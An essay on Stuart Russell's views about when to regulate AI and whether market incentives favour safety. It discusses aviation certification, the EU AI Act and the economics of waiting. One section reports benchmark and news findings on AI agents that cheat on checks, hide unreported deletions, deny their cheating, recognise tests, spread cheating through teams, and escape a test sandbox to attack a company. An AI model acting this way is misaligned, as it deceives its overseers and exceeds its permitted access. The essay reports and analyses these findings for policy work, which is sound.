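# Whether AI safety regulation is premature, and whether economic incentives can make developers build safe systems

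## What Russell argued in 2019

AI safety regulation limits the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do through binding public rules, backed by penalties or the power to keep a product off the market. People disagree about when governments should introduce such rules, and about how safe developers would make their systems without them, given that unsafe products lose money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, addressed both questions in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that general regulation of AI would make sense only once engineers knew how to build provably safe systems, and that strong economic incentives already pushed developers to build them. He has since changed his mind about timing, and from 2023 he has called for licensing, which would require official approval before a system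 is built or released. Both of his 2019 arguments start from his account of what is wrong with the usual way of building AI.

### Fixed objectives and uncertain ones

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. For example, a navigation program looks for the quickest route, and a chess program looks for a win. Control theory and statistics also work this way, by minimising a cost function or a measure of error.

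People cannot write down everything they care about. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gave the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then learns that their child is in the emergency room. A human driver would turn round, but the only objective of a car built on the standard model is to reach the airport. Russell thought social media already showed the problem at scale. Software that selects posts to maximise clicks can get more clicks by making users' views more extreme, because people with more extreme views tend to click more predictably.

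When a weak machine had the wrong objective, someone could switch it off, correct the objective and start again. Russell's worry is about much more capable machines. A machine can't achieve anything while it is off, so for almost any fixed objective, the best plan includes stopping people from switching it off.

Russell proposes a different design, in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, meaning everything a person might care about in how their life goes. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. It assigns probabilities to the different things a person might want and revises them as it learns from what people do.

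A worked example in the book shows why such a machine would let people stop it. Robbie, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for its user, Harriet, but is uncertain how much she would like it at that price. Robbie assigns equal probability to every value from −40 (she would hate the booking) to +60 (she would love it), for an average of +10. Robbie has three options.

| Option | What follows | Expected value to Harriet |
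|---|---|---|
| Book at once | Any value from −40 to +60, all equally likely | +10 |
| Switch itself off | No booking | 0 |
| Explain the plan and wait | 40% chance that she stops it (0); 60% chance that she agrees (average +30) | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18 |

Waiting has an expected value 8 higher than booking at once, because Harriet can refuse the bookings she doesn't want. Those make up 40 percent of the possibilities and have an average value of −20, so they lower the expected value of booking at once by 8. The result does not depend on these numbers. As long as Robbie is not certain what Harriet would decide, her decision provides information, and acting on more information cannot lower the expected value. Once Robbie is certain, asking gains nothing, so Robbie has no reason to defer.

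Russell goes on to relax several of this simple version's generous assumptions. One is that interrupting Harriet has no downside. If the downside were greater than 8, Robbie should book without asking. Another is that Harriet never makes a mistake. A machine has less reason to defer to someone who often chooses badly, and Russell would not want an autonomous car to let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. A harder problem is that Robbie's starting probabilities might leave out Harriet's real preferences. More evidence would then make the software more confident in a wrong answer, until it stopped asking. Russell's remedy is to rule nothing out in advance, but he knew of no working system that did this.

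His larger aim is "provably beneficial AI", meaning systems that can be mathematically proved, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. Such proofs exist for simple cases like the hotel, but for the general case he only sketches the kind of theorem he would like. Under that theorem, a machine with specified components would, with very high probability, serve humans almost as well as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could, however capable the components became. He acknowledges that the field was a long way from proving anything like this for intelligent machines in the real world. A proof also applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, computer scientists can prove that a password protocol is secure, but an attacker can still recover the password from the sound of the keyboard, because the proof treated the computer as a purely digital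 object.

### Why he expected money to favour safety

Russell lists economic incentives first among his reasons for optimism, partly because he expects customers to prefer machines that defer to them. Such machines can ask permission, offer a trial run and accept correction, none of which makes sense for a machine with a fixed objective. He made this argument most fully in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He said nobody would buy a personal assistant that misread its owner and might book a $20,000-a-night hotel room, or cancel a meeting with the vice president because of a dental appointment. He added that civil engineers do not advertise bridges that don't fall down, since staying up is part of what makes something a bridge. If he is right, the "safety tax" (the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer) is small, and making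 systems safer may even be profitable.

Russell also argues that because one careless company could ruin all the others, they all have a strong motive to form safety consortia and enforce safety standards. In his example, a parent is working late while a domestic robot looks after the children, who are hungry, and the refrigerator is empty. The robot has an estimate of the cat's nutritional value but not of its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat. Within hours, the incident has made headlines around the world and the entire domestic-robot industry is out of business, including the companies whose robots would not have cooked the cat.

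That last step was new, but Russell had been telling the cat story since at least June 2016, when he wrote *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* for Scientific American. That article makes the whole argument in one sentence, going directly from the cooked cat to the end of the industry. The essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* repeats it almost word for word and adds that a digital assistant would sell better if it adapted quickly to its owner. In a 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell stressed that the fear of such an incident gives companies a "huge incentive" to solve the problem long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. In these earlier versions, he predicts what customers and markets will do. In 2019 he also predicts what competitors will do together, which is harder to be confident about because each firm would gain from the others' caution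 whether or not it was careful itself.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification or test method, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Companies can enforce one on each other only if they have some leverage over a member that ignores it. Russell's main evidence that companies were starting to do this was the Partnership on AI, a consortium that included nearly all the leading technology companies. He quotes its promise to make AI research and technology "robust, reliable, trustworthy", which comes from its *Tenets*, eight statements that members "endeavor to uphold". The *Tenets* don't define "robust", name a test for it or set a consequence for falling short. The promise is a voluntary commitment, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. It shows that the companies were willing to agree publicly, but it is weak evidence that they would enforce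 standards on one another. Russell also pointed out that, as far as he knew, all the major players were publishing their safety research, and that China's stated policy was to cooperate against threats from AI.

The examples are also limited because the person harmed is always the customer. Harriet pays for a hotel she hates, and the family that bought the robot loses its cat. Customers have every reason to avoid such harm, but much less reason to pay to avoid an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and so is missing from the price. Russell's TED talk includes an example of an externality. An assistant finds that its owner has double-booked an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general, so it arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed. Russell told the story as a joke about whose wishes a machine should serve, and his design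 does require the machine to weigh everybody's preferences. But the owner in the story might well recommend the assistant, because it did what he needed.

Russell later gave more weight to externalities. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that leaving the market to sort good uses of AI from bad ones was unlikely to work, partly because of social externalities. He still argued in the same essay that economic incentives would favour rigorous standards early on, because failures would damage entire industries.

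### Why he thought general rules should wait

At the end of the book's seventh chapter, Russell suggests that the most important thing AI researchers can do for policy is to design systems that are, as far as possible, provably safe and beneficial. He writes that "only then will it make sense to attempt general regulation of AI."

Russell gives his reasons in the last chapter of *Human Compatible*. He thinks a government rule requiring AI systems to be safe and controllable would carry no weight, because the terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for achieving what they describe. Without a precise definition, an inspector could not tell whether a company had complied, and even with one, a company that sincerely wanted to comply would not know what to build.

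He then imagines that research has filled both gaps. Digital assistants manage people's money reliably, self-driving cars drive courteously, and theory and practice have established that the approach works. Regulators could then specify design templates, approved ways of building a system that have known safety properties. An application would have to conform to a template before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet, much as a phone app has to pass Apple's tests before it reaches the App Store. Companies could propose new templates if they proved that the templates met the safety requirements. There would also be channels for reporting problems and for updating software that misbehaved. In 2022 Russell repeated that researchers should agree on the templates first, so that policy-makers have something concrete to work from.

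Russell's reservations were about general regulation. In the book, he approves of narrower rules that already existed in 2019, such as European privacy law and a Californian ban on AI systems impersonating humans in certain circumstances. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, in the month the book came out, he went further, calling for a ban on impersonation almost everywhere and for a human to be involved in any decision with a significant legal effect on a person. He could also imagine systems one day having to pass safety checks before going on the internet, though he did not yet know what that regulation should require.

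Silicon Valley opposed regulation of any kind, Russell wrote, and he hoped that overcoming its resistance would not take a disaster the size of Chernobyl. This is a little hard to reconcile with his example of the cat, because an industry that one dead pet could destroy should need less persuading. The two passages are compatible if companies welcome standards they write themselves and resist those written by governments, but in that case safety depends a good deal on how strict the companies' own standards are.

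### His own reasons for caution

Russell follows his reasons for optimism with a section of serious doubts, beginning with self-driving cars. The first company to release a fully autonomous vehicle would win a large market, collect more data than its rivals and use that data to pull further ahead. A ride-hailing company that came second might go out of business. Russell thought this had created a race in which careful engineering seemed to matter less than impressive demonstrations and early launches. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to cut corners as well as a reason to be careful, and Russell does not say in the book which is stronger.

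Rivalry between nations has the same effect. Russell quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and calls this essentially correct. He also argues that everyone loses in a race to human-level AI if the problem of control isn't solved first.

His next caution is about timing, and it is in tension with his conclusion, one page later, that regulators should wait. He quotes the biologist Paul Berg, who helped to organise the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on the hazards of genetic engineering. Berg's lesson was that publicly funded scientists should work with the public to regulate a new technology as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate the research. In the final chapter, Russell estimates that corporations probably already accounted for most investment in AI research and development. By Berg's reasoning, the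 time for regulating AI was running out in 2019 or had already passed.

Russell describes the Asilomar conference as leading to a moratorium on the genetic modification of humans. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* instead describes a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different sources. Berg and his colleagues called for it in July 1974, seven months before the conference met, and scientists everywhere observed it. The conference then set standards that, according to Berg's essay on the meeting, allowed geneticists to proceed without endangering public health. Scientists therefore paused the research while its hazards were still unclear and before they had methods for doing it safely.

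Russell gives his last caution at the start of chapter 8, on proofs. When the future of humanity is at stake, he writes, good intentions, industry codes, legislation and economic incentives "are not enough", since all of them are fallible and often fail. He therefore turns to mathematics. He offers incentives as a reason to think that safer designs could catch on, so it would be unfair to read him as saying that the market will take care of safety. Proof also has a weakness, because someone has to make sure that people build only the proven designs. In 2022, Russell admitted that he was less hopeful about enforcement, given how badly the world had done at controlling malware.

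### The two arguments, premise by premise

Russell does not set out his arguments in numbered steps. He also never states premises 2, 6 and 10 below, but his conclusions do not follow without them.

The incentive argument:

1. Customers prefer systems that defer to them and learn what they want, so safer systems sell better.
2. When a system is unsafe, customers find out and blame its maker.
3. One company's serious failure can ruin its whole industry.
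4. Companies that fear such a failure will form consortia and enforce safety standards on one another.
5. These pressures begin long before human-level AI and grow stronger as it approaches.
6. They outweigh the pressure to cut corners in order to win a race.

Conclusion: economic incentives will lead developers to build safe systems.

The regulation argument:

7. A general safety rule works only if its terms are precise and engineers have a method for meeting it.
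8. In 2019 "safe and controllable" was not precise, and engineers had no such method.
9. Research can supply both, in the form of design templates backed by proofs.
10. Waiting for that research does less harm than regulating without it.

Conclusion: general regulation of AI should wait until engineers can build provably safe systems.

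## What a safety rule needs before it can be enforced

Russell thought general regulation should wait because a safety rule needs precise terms and a known way of complying, and "safe and controllable" had neither. Drink-driving law in the United States has what he thought was missing. It limits something the police can measure, the concentration of alcohol in a driver's blood. The limit is 0.08 percent in most states and 0.05 percent in Utah. The officer giving the test gains nothing from the result, and a driver over the limit can lose their licence.

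An enforceable safety rule has five parts: a defined property, a test, a pass mark, an independent checker and a sanction. Research can supply the first two. Setting the pass mark also requires deciding how much risk to accept. Alcohol affects drivers in Utah and Nevada in the same way, but the two states' legislators set different blood-alcohol limits.

### Applying the five parts to AI

If a law said only that AI systems must be safe and controllable, an inspector would first have to decide what those words meant. "Safe" could mean safe for the user, for people the user might harm, or for society as a whole. A chemistry answer that is harmless when given to a student could help a poisoner. "Controllable" doesn't specify who should be in control. The two requirements can also conflict, because a system that carries out every instruction is easy to control but would also obey someone who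 wants to build a weapon.

Unless a safety rule defines the property it requires, an inspector cannot choose a test or know what counts as passing. She could ask a chatbot a thousand questions, but she would have no reason to think they were the right ones. If the system did something harmful in one task out of a thousand, the company could call it safe, the inspector could disagree, and nothing in the law would settle the dispute.

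The last two parts need no research, so a government could hire inspectors and write large fines into the law straight away. But the inspectors would have nothing to check a system against, except perhaps the company's own tests. A court might also refuse to uphold a fine if the company could not have known in advance what the rule required.

Russell still thinks the definition is a problem. In January 2026 he told a German business newspaper that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but that it is hard to say exactly what "safe" means for AI. He said safety is fairly easy to define for a plane, because a plane shouldn't touch the ground unless you want it to. But people can use a general AI system in countless ways, so it is hardly possible to list all the harms it could cause. He would instead forbid particular kinds of behaviour, such as a system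 copying itself without permission.

### How regulators certify aircraft

Aviation regulators have turned Russell's one-line definition into numbers. American and European rules for large passenger aircraft require engineers to list the ways each system could fail and sort the failures by severity. More severe failures have to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical result | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
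|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

European guidance explains where the last figure came from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an assumption that the guidance itself calls arbitrary, and gave each an equal share:

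10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Manufacturers cannot show that they meet this target just by flying the aircraft. If a failure has probability *p* in each hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

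Engineers measure how often components fail and use those rates to calculate how often the whole system will fail. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. In case the calculation is wrong, the rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

The method works badly for software, even in aircraft. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same error whenever the same conditions arise, so a backup computer running the same program will make the error too. Regulators therefore accept a technical standard called DO-178C instead of requiring a failure probability for software. Under this standard, engineers write down what the software must do and trace the code back to those requirements. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercise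 every decision in the code.

Nobody can do this for a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any of them. The other parts of the method don't carry over well either. An aircraft has to be safe within stated limits of speed, height and weight, but people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Pumps fail by chance, but people who want a model's help with a weapon search for prompts that work and share them. Regulators also based their target on decades of accidents, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, and nobody should want to wait for one.

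Certification can also go wrong when all five parts exist. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The safety target was the same as for every other airliner, but a flight-control program relied on a single sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, who weren't independent enough.

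### Procedures and products

Like most technical standards, DO-178C was written by a committee of experts who worked on the text until they broadly agreed. Many of them came from the companies that would have to use the standard. This process brings in people who know the engineering, but it is slow, and the members can only write down methods they already have.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers how a company manages its AI work. To get a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor confirms this mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful behaviour, and the auditor doesn't have to test the company's models. Two companies could therefore hold the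 same certificate even if one accepted far more risk than the other.

A product test checks behaviour directly by giving the system a set of tasks and counting how often it fails. The quality of the company's record-keeping doesn't affect the score. The result applies only to the version tested, and developers replace their models every few months. A company also needs good procedures to notice problems after release and withdraw a faulty model, so a regulator might reasonably require both a product test and a certificate for procedures, though the certificate is weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

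The European Union found that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't meet its needs even as a standard for procedures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality-management system that EU law requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

### Europe's high-risk rules

The new standard is part of the most ambitious attempt so far to make an AI safety rule enforceable. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. Makers of general-purpose models, including the most capable models, have separate duties.

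The Act follows the model of European product-safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Legislators set general duties and leave the detail to standards bodies. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the people overseeing it must be able to stop it. "Appropriate" is hardly more precise than "safe". The legislators knew this and expected standards bodies to supply the detail in "harmonised standards", which the Commission requests for use with a particular law.

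Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text. Once a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system built to the standard is legally presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that it doesn't.

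This gives the committee a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has already received a complaint about the committee's membership and how openly the standards bodies work.

The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The full list covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, reported that CEN and CENELEC had moved the completion date from August 2025 to 2026. The Commission also expected the first standards in 2026, and it would then have to review them. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to apply the standards before then.

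The EU postponed the duties less than a week before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Its preamble gives the late standards as a reason, and also admits that national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems were behind schedule. Europe was therefore missing some of its checkers as well as its tests. These are the dates in force in December 2026:

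| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

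The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other guidance. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished. This is an improvement because slow drafting could have delayed the duties under the proposal, and some of the companies that the law will bind send experts to draft the standards.

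Even so, some effects of the postponement will be permanent. If a type of high-risk system is on sale before the duties take effect, its maker can keep selling it without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The extra sixteen months will therefore exempt more systems. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

The sanctions, by contrast, were ready. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also develops the general-purpose model inside them. It can demand access to these systems, inspect the company's premises, impose fines, and charge daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. Independent checking is much weaker. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment before sale applies only to biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, so a company that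 makes recruitment software assesses its own product.

The new ban shows how much easier it is to write a rule about a narrow property. It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, made without explicit consent, and it excludes cartoons. An inspector can look at the images a system produces. The ban is still somewhat vague about systems not intended to make such images, which are illegal only if the images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. But the EU brought the ban into force less than five months after adopting it, without a harmonised standard.

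### What testers can measure now

Tests for some kinds of dangerous behaviour in the most capable models already exist outside the European process. The security startup Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. One benchmark measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent passes the check on a task by cheating. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

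Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. The results varied enormously between models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
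| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Nobody could have produced a table like this in 2019. It also shows why certifying procedures isn't enough. The rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and a certificate for the company could cover the models at both ends. "Safe" is still too broad a word for what the tracker measures. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of its benchmarks, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

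The test can tell the best models from the worst, but it is not always precise enough to enforce a pass mark. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If the law set a limit of 5 percent, a regulator could not be confident whether this model met it. More runs would narrow the interval, but the rate would still be an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and real work includes many others.

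Rare failures are much harder to measure. By the same 3/*p* formula, about 300 clean runs can show that a model fails less than once in 100, but showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about 3 million. The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many times people will try to get past the safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons failed in 1.4 percent of single attempts, the lowest of the three rates on the tracker's front page. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about an even chance of getting past the safeguards at least once.

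An inspector also has to recognise cheating when it happens. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more trustworthy, though it is weaker evidence about loopholes that nobody planted. Asking the model whether it cheated is not much help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

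A more basic problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

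A model tested alone can also behave better than it will in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated by themselves did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so requiring each agent to pass a test alone could miss much of the problem.

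Tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A regulator that required such tests would need rules for conducting them safely.

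Most public safety data comes from developers testing their own models. Gray Swan is more independent than those developers because it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. No law requires a model to reach a particular score on Gray Swan's tracker. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

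### How much of Russell's premise still holds

Russell's premise still holds for a general requirement that AI be safe and controllable. Nobody has defined those terms precisely enough to enforce, and engineers have no proven way to build a highly capable system that meets them. Europe's experience also supports this premise. Legislators adopted broad duties and left the details to a committee, then had to postpone the duties when the committee was late.

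The premise no longer holds for narrower properties. A legislature could require agents to cheat in no more than 5 percent of runs on a private test, appoint an outside tester, and bar failing models from the market. The 5 percent limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was aviation's assumption of 100 catastrophic failures. Such a rule would have all five parts, though it could do harm if the test were poor.

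It would not meet the standard Russell now applies. In the January interview, he said that a rule is effective only if complying with it is certain to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction the acceptable level is probably zero. No test can show that a risk is zero, because the number of clean runs needed grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Aircraft certification would also fail this standard, since it accepts a small chance of disaster. The risk that worries Russell most still has no adequate test and no agreed pass mark.

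Waiting for research would not supply everything an enforceable rule needs. The Commission asked for European standards because a law was coming, and companies probably would not have written similar ones without that pressure. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that no law required, sets no limits on what a system may do. Legislators could learn from better science how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe, but they would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

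## Regulating now or waiting for evidence

Better research would improve safety rules, but waiting for it makes sense only if the delay would do less harm than regulating with today's knowledge. Russell never argues that it would. Governments have faced the same choice with many earlier technologies.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the problem of when to regulate a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can still control a technology while it is new, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

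Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, gives the example of a 1906 British royal commission on the dangers of motor cars, which worried mainly about the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. If Parliament had passed a strict law in 1906, it would probably have regulated dust rather than carbon dioxide.

Collingridge advised governments to keep their decisions flexible, rather than rely on better prediction, so that they could reverse the ones that turned out badly. The same advice applies to rules as well as technologies, since a bad rule can also be hard to remove.

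Under the precautionary principle, when an activity could do serious harm and the science is uncertain, people should take precautions or not do it at all. Some versions require whoever wants to go ahead to prove that the activity is safe. Critics reply that precautions can do harm too. Chesterman thinks people often invoke the principle for AI risks that are not uncertain in this way. For example, nobody may know the exact crash rate of self-driving cars, but crashes are a familiar harm, and regulators can compare them with those of human drivers. He accepts that the principle fits the risk of a general AI turning on its creators, because both the nature and the probability of that risk are unknown.

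### The case for waiting

Early rules can aim at the wrong risk. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, from early 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without using the terms "large language model", "transformer" or "generative", and did nothing to constrain agents that act independently. Policymakers at the time worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance. Legislators did add duties for general-purpose models before the Act became law, so a poor first draft can be improved, but they were lucky that ChatGPT came out while they were still negotiating.

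A rule can also block research that would have solved the problem. Bryan and Teodoridis point to growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with what users want. If so, a limit on model size adopted for safety could keep engineers from building safer models.

Their main historical example is nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of kinds of reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules increasingly favoured the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although even at the time experts didn't consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. Russell's design templates could have the same effect, because designs that few people have studied are the hardest to prove safe.

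But regulators were not the only cause of this lock-in. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research by Bryan that traces it to choices made for military reasons. Gans adds that markets push researchers towards too few designs, and that by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. A government that waits could therefore still end up with a poor design.

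Rules also do harm when they slow down useful technology. In *Regulating AI*, Furman gives examples, including cancer deaths that faster drug discovery would have prevented and road deaths that self-driving cars would have avoided. He also worries that a licensing body would protect established companies from new competitors, as medieval guilds did, and he is suspicious when technology giants are enthusiastic about regulation. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the EU's version of the precautionary principle weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating. Furman is therefore less fair to Europe when he describes its approach as delaying AI until it is proven absolutely safe.

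The economist Robin Hanson thought it was too early even for the research programme that Russell wanted. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson (2020) argued that nobody yet knew the rough outlines of advanced AI systems. They might turn out to be many small services, for instance, none of which could act on a global scale. He compared Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when the best response would have been to build up general resources and wait. Engineers, he wrote, had almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its failures. That objection was reasonable in 2020, but it is far weaker now because much of the wait for concrete designs is over. Companies sell AI agents to the public, and testers can count how often each one cheats.

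These arguments are compatible with some regulation. Bryan and Teodoridis would mostly let people sue after a harm has happened, but they accept restrictions in advance for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable".

### A worked example

The "option value of waiting" is what people gain by delaying a decision until they know more. The following example uses invented numbers to show when that gain is large enough to justify the delay.

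Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of harm. With no rule, the expected loss is 10 units. A government can adopt a rule now, which costs 2 units and prevents 60 percent of the harm, or it can wait and adopt a rule only if researchers confirm the danger. The later rule costs 1 unit and prevents 80 percent of the harm, because regulators would know more by then.

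The expected loss from regulating now is the cost of the rule plus the harm it fails to prevent:

2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6

The loss from waiting depends on *q*, the chance that a dangerous technology does its harm before the later rule is in place. In that case the loss is the full 100. Otherwise it is 1 for the rule and 20 for the remaining harm. The expected loss is:

0.1 × [100*q* + 21(1 − *q*)] = 2.1 + 7.9*q*

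If *q* is zero, waiting loses 2.1 and regulating now loses 6, so the option value of waiting is 3.9. About half of that comes from avoiding a rule that will probably prove unnecessary, and the rest comes from getting a better rule. Waiting loses more as *q* rises, and the government should regulate now if *q* is above about 49 percent.

If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 27 percent. It never falls below 25 percent, however large the harm, because the later rule always prevents more of that harm.

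So far the early rule has been permanent. Suppose instead that the government can replace it with the better rule once researchers confirm the danger. The early rule now only has to protect people in the meantime, and its expected loss, including the later replacement, is 4.1 + 1.9*q*. Waiting becomes much harder to justify:

| Harm if the technology is dangerous | Waiting is better than a permanent early rule if *q* is below | Waiting is better than a replaceable early rule if *q* is below |
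|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 3% |

The argument for waiting therefore relies heavily on lock-in, the risk that early rules will be hard to replace. When the possible harm is large, a cheap rule that officials can easily replace is worth having even if there is only a small chance that the harm will arrive before the evidence does.

The quality of the early rule matters just as much. If the rule targets the wrong risk and prevents only 40 percent of the harm, waiting is better than a permanent rule as long as *q* is below about 75 percent. If it prevents only 20 percent, the expected loss is 10, the same as with no rule.

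Governments can also reduce the harm itself, for example by improving cybersecurity or preparing for epidemics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes this approach to catastrophic risks and calls it resilience. If better preparation halved the harm from 100 to 50, waiting would be better than a permanent early rule as long as *q* was below about 74 percent. A government that wants to delay regulation therefore has a particularly good reason to spend money on preparation.

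### Two models of how people learn about harm

Economists have built formal models of how quickly society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous, a decision closely related to whether to regulate now or wait. They disagree mainly because they assume different things about how people learn whether the technology is dangerous.

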